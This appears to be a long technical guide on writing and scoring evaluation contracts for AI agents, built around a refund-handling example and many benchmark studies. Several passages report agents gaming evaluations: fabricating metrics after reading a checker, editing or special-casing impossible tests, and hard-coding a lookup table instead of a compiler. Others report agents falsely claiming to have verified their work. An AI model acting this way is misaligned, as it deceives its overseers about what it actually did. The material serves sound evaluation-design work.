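SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, each with tests from the project's own fix. For each problem, some tests fail on the original code and all pass on the fixed code, so the benchmark passes the first two pre-use tests by construction. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

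Many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

The largest group, 35.5% of the audited problems, had tests that were too narrow because they enforced details of one solution. For example, one problem asks for a change that lets a diagram tool read Python type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other function name fails with an import error.

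Another 18.8% had tests that covered work nobody had requested. In one case, the original repair fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure covers only problems that o3 struggled with, so it is weak evidence about the rest. But the flawed problems, about 82 of them, already make up 16% of the whole benchmark. Selecting problems this way was also more likely to turn up tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient, because o3 would more often pass a test that accepts incomplete work.

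OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks from the histories of software projects, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others accept incomplete repairs. Human reviewers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks.

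The checker for R2 could be too narrow in the same way. Suppose the reference run entered the reason code "DUPLICATE" and the checker compares the whole refund record with that run's record. An agent that enters "charged twice" would fail, although no clause mentions a reason code. Bercovich traces such errors to authors who build a checker from their own solution instead of from the instructions. To fix this, the checker can ignore the reason field or, if the accounts department needs the code, the contract can add a clause that requires it.

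Bercovich suggests looking for valid alternatives by running several agents and reading their failures. If many of them reach the same "wrong" answer, the task author should re-examine the checker. The author can also temporarily add hints that name the method. If an agent then passes, the checker accepts that method, and the hard part was choosing it. If the agent still fails, the checker may be at fault. After any repair, the author should rerun the reference solution, because the repair may have made the task impossible.

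### Robot checkers that err in both directions

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) shows why a contract should be tested on both wrong runs and valid alternatives. It introduces SimAudit, a system for auditing simulated robot tasks, and applies it to 142 tasks from three benchmarks. A phantom success is a false pass, such as when a robot gets credit for shaking a bottle it has only lifted 3 cm. A silent failure is a correct run marked as a failure. In one task, a robot can pick up two bottles, one in each hand, and still fail because the checker also requires both bottles to be at the centre of the table, which the instruction doesn't mention.

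SimAudit works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the instruction and writes down what must be true for success. It separately reads the checker's code and writes down what the checker accepts.
2. The model proposes up to four situations where the two should disagree, and predicts the checker's verdict on each.
3. The model writes a short program that creates the situation in the simulator, using the robot's own movements where possible. The original checker then judges it.
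4. A second model looks at images from several cameras and decides whether the robot has followed the instruction. This reviewer never sees the code, so the checker's logic can't influence it.

The first model proposed 568 situations, and the checker returned the predicted verdict in 183. The reviewer rejected about two thirds of those, often because the situation could exist only if the simulator teleported an object into place. After removing repeats, the researchers had 61 defects in 49 tasks. Two people independently confirmed all 61 and found no real defects in a sample of 50 rejected cases. The tasks may have more defects, because the model could propose only four situations per task.

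The researchers repaired the checkers and scored the same robot runs again:

| Benchmark | Tasks with a defect | Phantom successes | Silent failures | Change in success rates, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 25 | 20 | 11 | −2.7 to −3.9 |
| RoboCasa365 | 13 | 17 | 1 | 0 to −3.8 |
| RoboDojo | 11 | 3 | 9 | +0.9 to +9.1 |

Most of RoboCasa365's defects inflated scores, while most of RoboDojo's lowered them, so no single correction would suit both. The rankings of the robot control models stayed the same on all three benchmarks. On RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, the researchers rescored only tasks with known defects, so the score changes across each full benchmark would probably be smaller.

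Averages also hide large changes on single tasks. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to click a bell, but the checker accepted a gripper that stopped above the bell without touching it. With the repaired checker, the success rate of the X-VLA model fell from 95% to 20%, while all the successes of another model, LingBot-VA, still counted.

Sixteen defects came from indirect evidence. For example, RoboTwin's checkers read the last command sent to the gripper instead of the position of its fingers, so a robot could get credit for placing an object it was still holding. A refund checker has the same defect if it checks for a call to the refund tool instead of checking the payment record.

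Song and colleagues also tested the repaired checkers, which accepted 1,233 expert runs. They kept the situations that had revealed the defects as permanent tests. An audit averaged $0.78 in model calls and 18 minutes per task. A shop could audit its own contract in much the same way, but constructed cases can't replace a later audit of real runs that passed.

### Two readers must agree

The last test is for ambiguity in the request or the clauses. Bercovich imagines two experts who each write a checker from the same task description. If the description is clear, any solution that passes one checker should pass the other. Anthropic suggests a version that takes less work, in which two experts independently judge whether a run has passed.

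For the refund, the shop could give the refunds manager and a support supervisor the customer's request, the contract and a dozen runs, but not the checkers' verdicts. Suppose in one run the agent cancels the second charge before the bank has processed it. The customer keeps the $40, but the payment record contains no refund. The manager passes the run because the customer has paid only once, and the supervisor fails it because R2 uses the word "refunds". As the contract's owner, the manager can settle this by stating in the contract that cancelling a pending charge counts as a refund. The checker should then test whether the customer has paid exactly $40 for the order.

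Even short requests can be ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a database question about "the country with the smallest population". If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one.

The two readers should also know the work. Bercovich wants reviewers who could solve the task themselves. Anyone who defends an unstated rule as standard in their field should, according to Bercovich, cite an authoritative source, which in the shop would be the written refund policy.

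Language models can help find problems, but a person should make the final decision. Bercovich describes a model that flagged a task's instructions as insufficient because a test assumed a person was under three metres tall.

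## Deciding how much of the contract the agent sees

Once the contract passes its tests, the shop has to decide how much of it to show the agent. It can show everything, including the checkers' code and the test data. It can state R1 to R7 and hide the checkers. It can also hold back some of the clauses.

The main reason to show the agent more of the contract is fairness. An agent can't meet a requirement that nobody told it about, so we learn little about its ability by failing it for breaking a secret rule. But an agent that sees too much may satisfy a check without meeting the requirement, which is the main reason to show less. For example, if the checker for R4 searches the reply for "$40", an agent that has read this code can pass by writing "your order cost $40", which doesn't tell the customer about the refund.

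### What the agent has to be told

Hidden tests can enforce rules that the task description omits or contradicts. The Decoder reports that one SWE-bench Pro task description asked for a single space while the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. In its audit of that benchmark, OpenAI counted a task as underspecified if its hidden tests enforced a requirement that the agent could not reasonably infer.

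That standard helps in choosing which clauses to hold back. A competent support worker knows without being told that a refund shouldn't alter other customers' records, so the shop could leave R3 unstated to test the agent's judgment. The shop has to tell the agent about R5, because some shops would want the agent to retry the payment service instead of escalating.

The shop can also disclose a grading constraint without showing the check. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that its prompt tells models not to modify the tests, because the project's own tests will grade the solution. Without this warning, a model might rename a method, produce correct code and still fail.

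Visible tests can raise an agent's score even if the agent doesn't game them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared coding agents that could see the tests for earlier requests in the same codebase with agents that couldn't. The visible tests helped agents avoid breaking existing features and revealed names and conventions that later work relied on. Some of that information probably belonged in the task description.

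### When the agent can see the check

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a machine-learning model and report three measures of its quality. The agent read the checker's code and worked out that the checker never loaded the trained model. The agent then made up plausible numbers and saved an empty model file. This passed the visible checks, and only a recalculation on hidden data exposed the fabrication.

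Restricting what agents could reach in the test environment, for example by removing files meant only for the grader, cut the rate of such exploits by 5.7 percentage points (a relative reduction of 87.7%) without lowering task success.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) varied agents' access to the tests in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests for 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks so that no correct solution could pass, and told agents to follow the task description. Any pass therefore meant the agent had broken the specification. When it could read and edit the tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks in the version with contradictory tests.

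Hiding the tests cut the rate to nearly zero, partly because of the experiment's design, since an agent can hardly aim for a wrong answer it has never seen. Hiding them also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected value.

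Letting the agent report a faulty task also helped. When agents could stop and ask for human intervention, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. These are 2025 models, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but the option is easy to offer.

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the intended task. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 did this in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the scoring function there. But the two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of visibility.

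In a small one-week replication published by BlueDot in December 2025, o3 gamed all 10 runs of one RE-Bench task, according to an LLM judge. Clearer instructions made no difference, but a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to 3 in 10. The project never hid the scoring function, so it confirms that o3 games this task but doesn't show why.

### Visible tests and held-out tests

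Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much a visible test score can overstate the quality of the work. Their 30 tasks range from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Each has a written specification, visible tests that the agent can run, and held-out tests that it never sees. If s_val is the share of visible tests passed and s_test is the share of held-out tests passed, the gap is

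Δ = s_val − s_test

In the database task, the visible tests check one feature at a time, such as joining two tables or grouping rows. The held-out tests, which the agent doesn't see, combine these features in a single query. According to the specification, users will combine them, so the held-out tests are fair to the agent because they add no new requirements.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did far worse on the held-out ones. Claude Code's average gap between the two was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the surrounding software searched for solutions. Large gaps were more common on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in reference program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

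The most extreme example involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The program it produced looked up answers in that table instead of compiling code, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same search had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search software selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

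Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", which suggests more cheating than they found. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an honest but weak agent would have a gap too. A large gap is therefore a reason to read the runs before concluding that the agent cheated.

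Showing the agent more tests had mixed results. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but the compiler's gap grew by 25 points. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points, so a few tests may account for the improvement.

Even a large visible test suite can omit a whole type of case. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision with a suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the gap came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, because the suite of 900 had only valid ones. A set of refund cases in which every customer really paid twice would have the same weakness, since it would never test R7.

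How held-out tests are chosen affects what they can catch. *EvilGenie* (2025) withholds a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10 tests, without telling the agent. This can catch an agent that memorises the visible answers. But a random sample resembles the remaining tests, so it would miss any type of case that the full suite omits.

### Telling the agent its budget

Some checks are safe to show the agent because they measure exactly what the owner wants. If a contract limits a run to 50,000 tokens (the units of text a language model processes), an agent that tries to pass the check is trying to stay within the limit. It might still do worse work to save tokens, so the other clauses need their own checks.

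Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, tested explicit budgets on 70 coding problems. One agent wrote code, and a second ran it against tests and either approved it or asked for changes. Each problem was attempted under two conditions:

| | With a contract | Without a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 50,000 | None |
| Maximum rounds of revision | 3 | 6 |
| Told the remaining budget | Yes | No |
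| Average tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The contract cut token use by 90%, but the experiment can't show how much of the saving came from telling the agents about the budget. The agents with a contract also had half as many rounds, which would reduce token use even if they weren't told about a limit. To isolate the effect of disclosure, an experiment would need to give both groups the same limits and tell only one group about them.

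The agents solved 37 problems with a contract and 42 without one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but this doesn't show that the two conditions perform equally well. A rough calculation from the p-value gives a 95% range for the contract's effect from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 16, and a loss that large would matter to a team that cares about finishing the work.

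Ye and Tan's other experiments are similarly limited as evidence about disclosure. In 24 crisis-communication scenarios, agents with a stated quality threshold and a cap on revisions used 23% fewer tokens. One agent without either constraint kept evaluating its work and never submitted it. On 50 logic puzzles, success rose from 70% in an "urgent" mode to 86% in a "balanced" mode, but the balanced mode also allowed more reasoning and more time.

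A stated budget still needs enforcement. In the fourth experiment, where three agents worked in sequence on each of 50 research topics, one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the software stopped it. The software can count the tokens in a model call only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but can't always prevent an overrun.

### Agreeing on what "done" means

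Agents can also help write the success criteria before work starts. In a March 2026 account of long-running coding agents, an engineer at Anthropic describes a system with three agents. A planner turns a short request into a specification, a builder writes the software, and an evaluator tests it. Before each stage, the builder proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on a "sprint contract".

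For a program that lets users create video games, one stage had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The evaluator clicked through the running program, and the stage failed if any grade fell below its threshold. The finished program had a playable game, whereas a single agent given the same request produced a game that didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system cost more than 20 times as much. Because this was a single comparison in which several things changed at once, it doesn't show how much the agreements contributed.

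The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment because early versions found real faults but approved the work anyway. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the separate stages and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. The evaluator still found important gaps, including a music program's recording button that didn't record anything.

The failures reported in *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) show what can happen when an agent sets its own test as it works. The researchers examined 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, using the Kimi K3 model in a harness called openJiuwen. The agent failed 45 tasks and wrote a closing report for 35 of them. All 35 reports stated that the agent had verified every requirement. If the agent also made this claim for all 18 tasks it passed, at most 18 of the 53 claims (34%) could have been true.

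One task was to design a game console whose video output matched a reference pixel by pixel. The agent couldn't see the reference, so it built its own model of the console for comparison. After fixing some real faults, it compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the console's output, found no difference and declared success. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In another harness, the same AI model fixed the remaining fault and passed, so the task was possible without seeing the reference.

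A reminder to check every requirement didn't help much. openJiuwen gave this reminder on 54 of the 63 tasks, but it didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched runs that Li and colleagues read closely. On the console task, the agent spent seven more turns repeating the same faulty comparison.

In Anthropic's system, a second agent reviewed the criteria before the builder started, so the builder couldn't quietly change the test to fit its results. This seems a sensible safeguard, but the two accounts involve different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them how much it helps.

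Agents are also unreliable at writing checks. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen et al., 2026) gave four coding agents 291 written requirements and asked for checks that reject violations and accept valid work. No agent succeeded on more than 63% of the tasks, and a common error was to demand details of the example program that the requirement didn't mention. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), the best agent's tests caught only 55% of planted faults, although programs written by the same agents passed up to 93% of the reference tests. Two agents can therefore agree on a poor definition of "done", so the contract's owner should review the definition before work begins.

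### A working rule for each use

During development, the shop should show the agent every clause and a set of checks that it can run but not edit. The agent needs feedback to improve, which justifies some risk that it will fit its work to those checks. The shop should keep other cases hidden to test whether the improvement carries over to them, and it should let the agent report a clause that looks wrong.

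To compare agents, the shop should give each one the same clauses and hide the checkers and test data from all of them. If it holds back a clause such as R3 to test judgment, it should report that result separately. It should also review both passes and failures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers used AI judges to look for passing solutions that exploited gaps in the tests, and for hidden tests that relied on assumptions the task didn't support.

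When the contract is used to accept delivered work, the owner should approve the full list of requirements before the work starts and give all of it to the agent. The final checks should use new cases, run where the agent can't alter them, and test only the agreed requirements. If the work fails because of an unstated requirement, the owner should amend the contract and request the change without counting a failure against the agent. If the shop tells the agent exactly which hidden case it failed, it should use a new one in the next round.

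## Scoring one run: from clause verdicts to a contract verdict

When a run ends, each checker gives a verdict on its own clause, and the shop needs a rule for turning those verdicts into one. Let vᵢ be 1 if the run met clause i and 0 if it didn't, and count only the n clauses that apply to the run. Three rules are common:

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict conjunction | v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ | 1 if every clause passed, otherwise 0 |
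| Clause pass rate | (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) ÷ n | A share between 0 and 1 |
| Weighted threshold | w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ θ | Fulfilled or not fulfilled |

The weighted threshold comes from Ye and Tan, who define a contract as seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

A contract specifies the input, the output, the skills the agent may use, the resource limits, the time limit, the success criteria and the events that end the contract. Φ pairs each success criterion with a weight. The agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it met add up to at least the threshold θ.

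This example uses only clauses R1 to R5 of the refund contract to keep the arithmetic short. It assumes the payment record is readable, so R5 doesn't apply. The weights are 0.2 for R1 (identity check), 0.5 for R2 (correct refund), 0.2 for R3 (no other changes) and 0.1 for R4 (telling the customer the amount). The threshold θ is 0.8.

| What the agent got wrong | Strict verdict | Clause pass rate | Weighted score | Fulfilled? |
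|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | 4/4 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Omitted the amount from its reply | Fail | 3/4 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Skipped the identity check | Fail | 3/4 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Changed another record | Fail | 3/4 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Refunded the wrong amount | Fail | 3/4 | 0.5 | No |

The clause pass rate gives all four faulty runs the same score. The weighted score separates some of them, but it still accepts a refund to a customer the agent never verified, because passing the other clauses outweighs the missing check. The strict rule rejects that run, but it also rejects the run with the forgotten amount. Under the strict rule, a single minor clause can determine the verdict, as when the turn-taking rule cut Claude 3.7's joint scores to zero.

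The run that skipped the identity check scores exactly the threshold, so a simple checker would fail it because of a rounding error. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 comes to 0.7999999999999999. Whole-number weights (2, 5, 2 and 1, with a threshold of 8) avoid the problem.

The time of scoring can also change the verdict. In Ye and Tan's framework, an active contract becomes fulfilled once the score reaches θ. If the shop's software scored the refund continuously, the contract could close right after the refund, when R1, R2 and R3 already add up to 0.9. The agent would not yet have written to the customer, and it could still damage another record. Prohibitions such as R3 therefore need a verdict at the end of the run.

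Resource limits have no weights in this framework. An agent that exceeds its token budget before meeting the success criteria ends in a separate state, "violated", however close its score was to θ. A token limit is therefore absolute, but an agent can fail an identity check and still succeed if the other criteria it meets have enough weight to reach θ. The contract's author can prevent this by setting θ to the total weight, which restores strict conjunction.

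### Clauses that nothing can offset

Raising θ to 0.85 would also catch the skipped identity check. If the weights add up to 1, a clause is in effect mandatory when

wᵢ > 1 − θ

A threshold of 0.85 makes R1, R2 and R3 mandatory, so a run can still pass only if R4 is the only clause it fails. But whether a clause is mandatory also depends on the other weights. Suppose the shop adds R6, which requires evidence of the duplicate charge, with a weight of 0.5, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. R1's weight falls to 0.13. A run that skips only the identity check now scores 0.87 and passes again, although nobody meant to relax R1.

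It is safer to list the mandatory clauses and weight only the rest. A run then satisfies the contract when every applicable mandatory clause passes and

(weights of the other clauses it met) ÷ (weights of all the other clauses) ≥ θ

For the refund, R1, R2, R3 and R5 should be mandatory. If only R4 remains, its weight doesn't matter, because the weighted share of remaining clauses satisfied can only be 0 or 1. The shop only has to decide whether the agent must tell the customer the amount.

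Weights become useful when there are several lesser clauses. Suppose the reply should also give an arrival date and a case number. The amount has a weight of 0.6, the date 0.3 and the case number 0.1, and the threshold is 0.6. A reply with only the amount scores 0.6 and passes. A reply with the date and case number but no amount scores 0.4 and fails. A run without the identity check fails whatever the reply contains.

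Mind2Web 2, a web-search benchmark, already uses a version of this rule. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, describes it as "gate-then-average": any failed critical item makes the score zero, and otherwise the score is the average of the non-critical items. *PPT-Eval* objects that this hides real progress. In one of its tasks, the agent added a required circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place and didn't update a related chart. The gate would score this attempt zero, so *PPT-Eval* uses a softer formula that awards partial credit.

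The objection makes sense for a researcher who wants to know whether an agent is improving. It is less persuasive for the shop, which gains nothing from a partly authorised refund. The shop can keep the gate for its verdict and still record the clause results to help engineers diagnose failures.

AgentPex, the rule-extracting checker from Sharma and colleagues, caps the score instead of setting it to zero:

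score = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores)

Critical checks have weight 3, important ones 2 and low-priority ones 1. A run can't score higher than any of its critical checks, so if one scores 40 out of 100, the run scores at most 40. With pass-or-fail clauses, this cap works as a gate, and a run that fails a critical clause scores 0.

Adjusting the clause weights may not be worth much effort. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and their verdicts fixed and changed only how the verdicts were combined. Neither a different weighting scheme nor a hierarchy of criteria brought consistent gains, which suggests working on the clauses before their weights. The comparison covered only ways of averaging, so it isn't evidence against mandatory clauses.

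Song also sorts each run by its worst problem into one of five classes, from most to least severe: prohibited action, incorrect conclusion, avoidable abstention, appropriate abstention and correct resolution. A refund without an identity check is a prohibited action, however good the rest of the run was. The run in which the agent didn't mention the amount doesn't clearly fit any of the classes.

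### Completion and partial credit in practice

Some benchmarks report both a strict score and a partial one. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 322 simple jobs that clients had paid for on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria per job, labelled each one critical, important, optional or pitfall (something to avoid), and graded the agents' work. The strict score, called the completion rate, is the share of jobs that pass every critical and important criterion. The partial score, called the rubric score, is the average share of a job's criteria that the agent passed.

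Job completion and rubric score can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose a job has six critical or important criteria and four optional ones. An agent that meets only the six critical or important criteria completes the job with a rubric score of 60%. An agent that misses one critical criterion but meets all the others scores 90% without completing the job.

On the first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. These are 2025 models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. After one round of human feedback on failed jobs, completion rose by 11.5 to 14 points, but the average rubric score rose by only 6 to 9. This may be because fixing the last missing criterion completes a job but adds only a little to its rubric score.

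Yi and colleagues' completion rule leaves out the pitfall criteria. A deliverable could contain an error described in a pitfall criterion and still count as complete if no critical or important criterion covers it. A shop that used this rule should label R3 as critical rather than as a pitfall.

The legal software company Harvey uses strict conjunction in its benchmark of more than 1,200 legal tasks, so an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, call this "all-pass grading". In one task, the agent must review the documents for a fictional $458 million acquisition and report which contracts a change of ownership would affect. The report is graded on 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. Grupen et al. argue that a report with eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missing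 risk could change the terms of the deal or surface after it closes.

This is a good argument for failing work that misses a risk, but Harvey's criteria also cover formatting choices, and all-pass grading treats a formatting error as seriously as a missed risk. A memo that a lawyer will review anyway may still save time if it meets 56 of 57 criteria. All-pass grading fits best when nobody will catch an omission later. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) independently adopted it for open-ended legal research.

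Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports both scores on Harvey's 120 private tasks. Two LLM judges grade every submission, and the results are averages of the two:

| Model | Tasks with every criterion met | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Muse Ember | 25.0% | 95.5% |
| Wonder | 23.8% | 96.0% |
| Wonder Full | 23.3% | 96.1% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 94.6% |

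Grupen and colleagues added 500 tasks in *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (2026) and kept the rule because they found it the best way to identify agents ready for autonomous legal work. The table partly supports them, since the first and last rows differ by 1.7 points in criteria and 10.8 points in tasks. But with only 120 tasks, task-score differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, so a wider spread doesn't always mean a more reliable ranking.

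### Why longer contracts have lower rates

If an agent meets each clause with probability p, and the clauses are independent, its strict satisfaction rate on n clauses is pⁿ. At 97% per clause:

| Number of clauses | Strict satisfaction rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 89% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 54% |
| 57 | 18% |

To satisfy a 57-clause contract 90% of the time, the agent would have to meet each clause about 99.8% of the time. *Parthenon Law* (2026) gives a similar explanation for results on Harvey's public tasks, which have a median of 57 criteria. Its strongest baseline passed every criterion on only 11.8% of those tasks.

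Real clauses aren't independent. An agent that opens the wrong order will probably refund the wrong payment and tell the customer the wrong thing. With ten clauses that each pass in 97% of runs, the strict rate could be anywhere from 70%, if no two clauses fail in the same run, to 97%, if all ten always fail together.

The legal results suggest that failures cluster. If Gemini 4 Argon had a 96.3% chance of meeting each of 57 independent criteria, it would pass about 12% of tasks, but it passed 27%. The comparison is rough because the private tasks vary in length and may be shorter than the public ones.

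Strict rates on contracts of different lengths are therefore not comparable. If a shop's strict rate falls from 89% to 74% after it adds six clauses, the agent may not have changed. The shop can check by rescoring the old runs under the new contract, if it kept their trajectories and final states, or by comparing the old and new runs on the clauses that both contracts share.

The clause pass rate has a different weakness, in that it depends on how finely the author divides the requirements. Suppose the author splits R4 into three clauses, requiring the reply to mention a refund, give a number and give the currency. A run that fails only the identity check now scores 5/6 instead of 3/4. Its strict verdict doesn't change, because the requirements are the same.

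An agent's overall score also depends on how verdicts are combined across tasks. *Interlock* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, either pools all criterion verdicts or scores each task separately and averages the scores, depending on the benchmark. If an agent meets 2 of 4 clauses on one task and 54 of 60 on another, pooling gives 87.5% and averaging gives 70%. The pooled score is higher because 60 of the 64 clauses belong to the second task. A report should state which method it used.

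### When every step passes and the task fails

The same formulas can score a single step of a run. Hasan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDisaster*, built 2,921 disaster-analysis tasks, such as finding a route to a shelter around flooded roads. In their system, a coordinating agent gives a specialist agent a small contract for each step. The contract sets out the subgoal, the context, the type and format of the output, the evidence it needs and the conditions for finishing. A program then checks the step:

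step score = 1 − (failed checks ÷ all checks)

This is a clause pass rate for one step, and the researchers used it as a training reward. They added up an agent's step scores over the run, so the total isn't a satisfaction rate. Five steps that each pass three of four checks score 3.75 in total, more than the 3 for three perfect steps, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for long runs and repeated actions.

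After training, the agents scored 100% for choosing tools and supplying the right inputs, but 90.1% for answer accuracy, all as judged by GPT-5.5. In one failure, the question asked which quarter of an image had the largest area of severe damage. The agents gathered valid evidence but chose the quarter with the most severely damaged buildings. The paper also reports a "contract satisfaction" figure of 88.9%, which is GPT-5.5's rating of final answers, not an average of the step scores.

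Robots have the same problem. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RUIBench*, a November 2026 study of agents that control robot arms, added automatic checks to two actions, grasping and placing. The checks agreed with 88.6% of 149 human-verified labels. The researchers then ran 60 simulated episodes under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Task success | Failed episodes where the agent claimed success |
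|---|---|---|
| No checks | 73.3% | 87.5% |
| Agent told about failed actions | 73.3% | 81.2% |
| Agent told, and failed actions retried | 66.7% | 75.0% |

The checks reduced false claims of success but didn't raise task success. The figure for retries is lower by four episodes, which could be chance. Only 2 of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp.

The experiment tested whether feedback about actions helps an agent, and failed retries explain part of the disappointing result. But an agent can also fail a task after performing every action correctly. On a real robot, Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the spacing between them, then wrongly declared the task complete. Checking each placement can't replace checking the whole row, so a contract needs at least one clause about the finished result, however many it has about the steps.

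### Clauses and runs without a verdict

A clause that doesn't apply should drop out of both the score and the total. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) does this with its graded dimensions. When a dimension can't be assessed, the formula divides by the sum of the remaining dimensions' weights, if that sum is above zero.

Suppose R5 has a weight of 0.5 and the payment service is down. The agent refunds nothing and escalates, as it should. R1, R2 and R4 don't apply because there is no refund to make. The agent meets R3 and R5, whose weights add up to 0.7, so without an adjustment this perfect run would fall below the threshold of 0.8. Dividing by the total weight of the clauses that apply, also 0.7, gives the correct score of 1.

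Counting inapplicable clauses as passes causes the opposite error. If R5 counts as a pass when the service is working, the clause pass rate of a run with one failure rises from 3/4 to 4/5. Where possible, the test case rather than the agent's actions should determine which clauses apply. If R2 applied only when the agent issued a refund, the agent could avoid R2 by doing nothing.

A verdict is indeterminate when the clause applies but the checker can't reach a conclusion. Song counts this as a failure for rules about safety or abstention, but for quality rules leaves it out of the denominator and reports it separately. For example, R1 fails if a damaged log makes it impossible to tell whether the agent checked the customer's identity, while the clarity score omits a reply if the judge can't decide whether it was clear.

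Under the strict rule, the whole run fails if any clause definitely fails. If the only problem is an undecided quality clause, the run should stay undecided too. If 80 of 100 runs pass, 12 fail and 8 are undecided, the pass rate among decided runs is 80 out of 92, or 87%. The true pass rate across all 100 lies between 80% and 88%, depending on how the 8 would have turned out. The shop should also publish the number of undecided runs, because judges may struggle most with unusual runs, which could also be the worst ones.

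Infrastructure faults can invalidate a whole run. If the test server crashes, the run doesn't measure the agent's performance, and the engineer should repeat it. But it isn't always clear whether the infrastructure or the agent is at fault. Vals AI's software used to fail a run when the conversation exceeded the model's context window, and now it compresses the conversation and continues. It also used to end the run if a model stopped without formally finishing, and now it prompts the model to go on. Either event could reasonably count as the agent's failure, so the rule should be in writing before anyone sees the results. Vals AI reran every model after these changes and warns that the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

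Faults in the contract do the most damage under strict scoring. Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the 120 private tasks. If those tasks have about as many criteria each as the public ones, the 17 were roughly a quarter of one percent of the total, and leaving them in would hardly have affected the clause pass rate. But each unsolvable criterion makes its whole task impossible to pass under strict scoring, so if all 17 were in different tasks, no agent could have scored above 86%.

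## Scoring many runs: reliability, uncertainty and release decisions

An agent can handle a refund request correctly once and skip the identity check the next time it gets the same request, so the refunds manager learns very little from one passing run. Suppose the shop runs the duplicate-charge case ten times and the agent satisfies the whole contract in eight of them. The average satisfaction rate is 80%, which estimates the share of similar requests the agent will handle properly.

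Two other measures use the same ten runs. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs passes, and pass^k is the probability that all k pass. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k to measure how reliably customer-service agents behave over repeated attempts. With n runs and c passes, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

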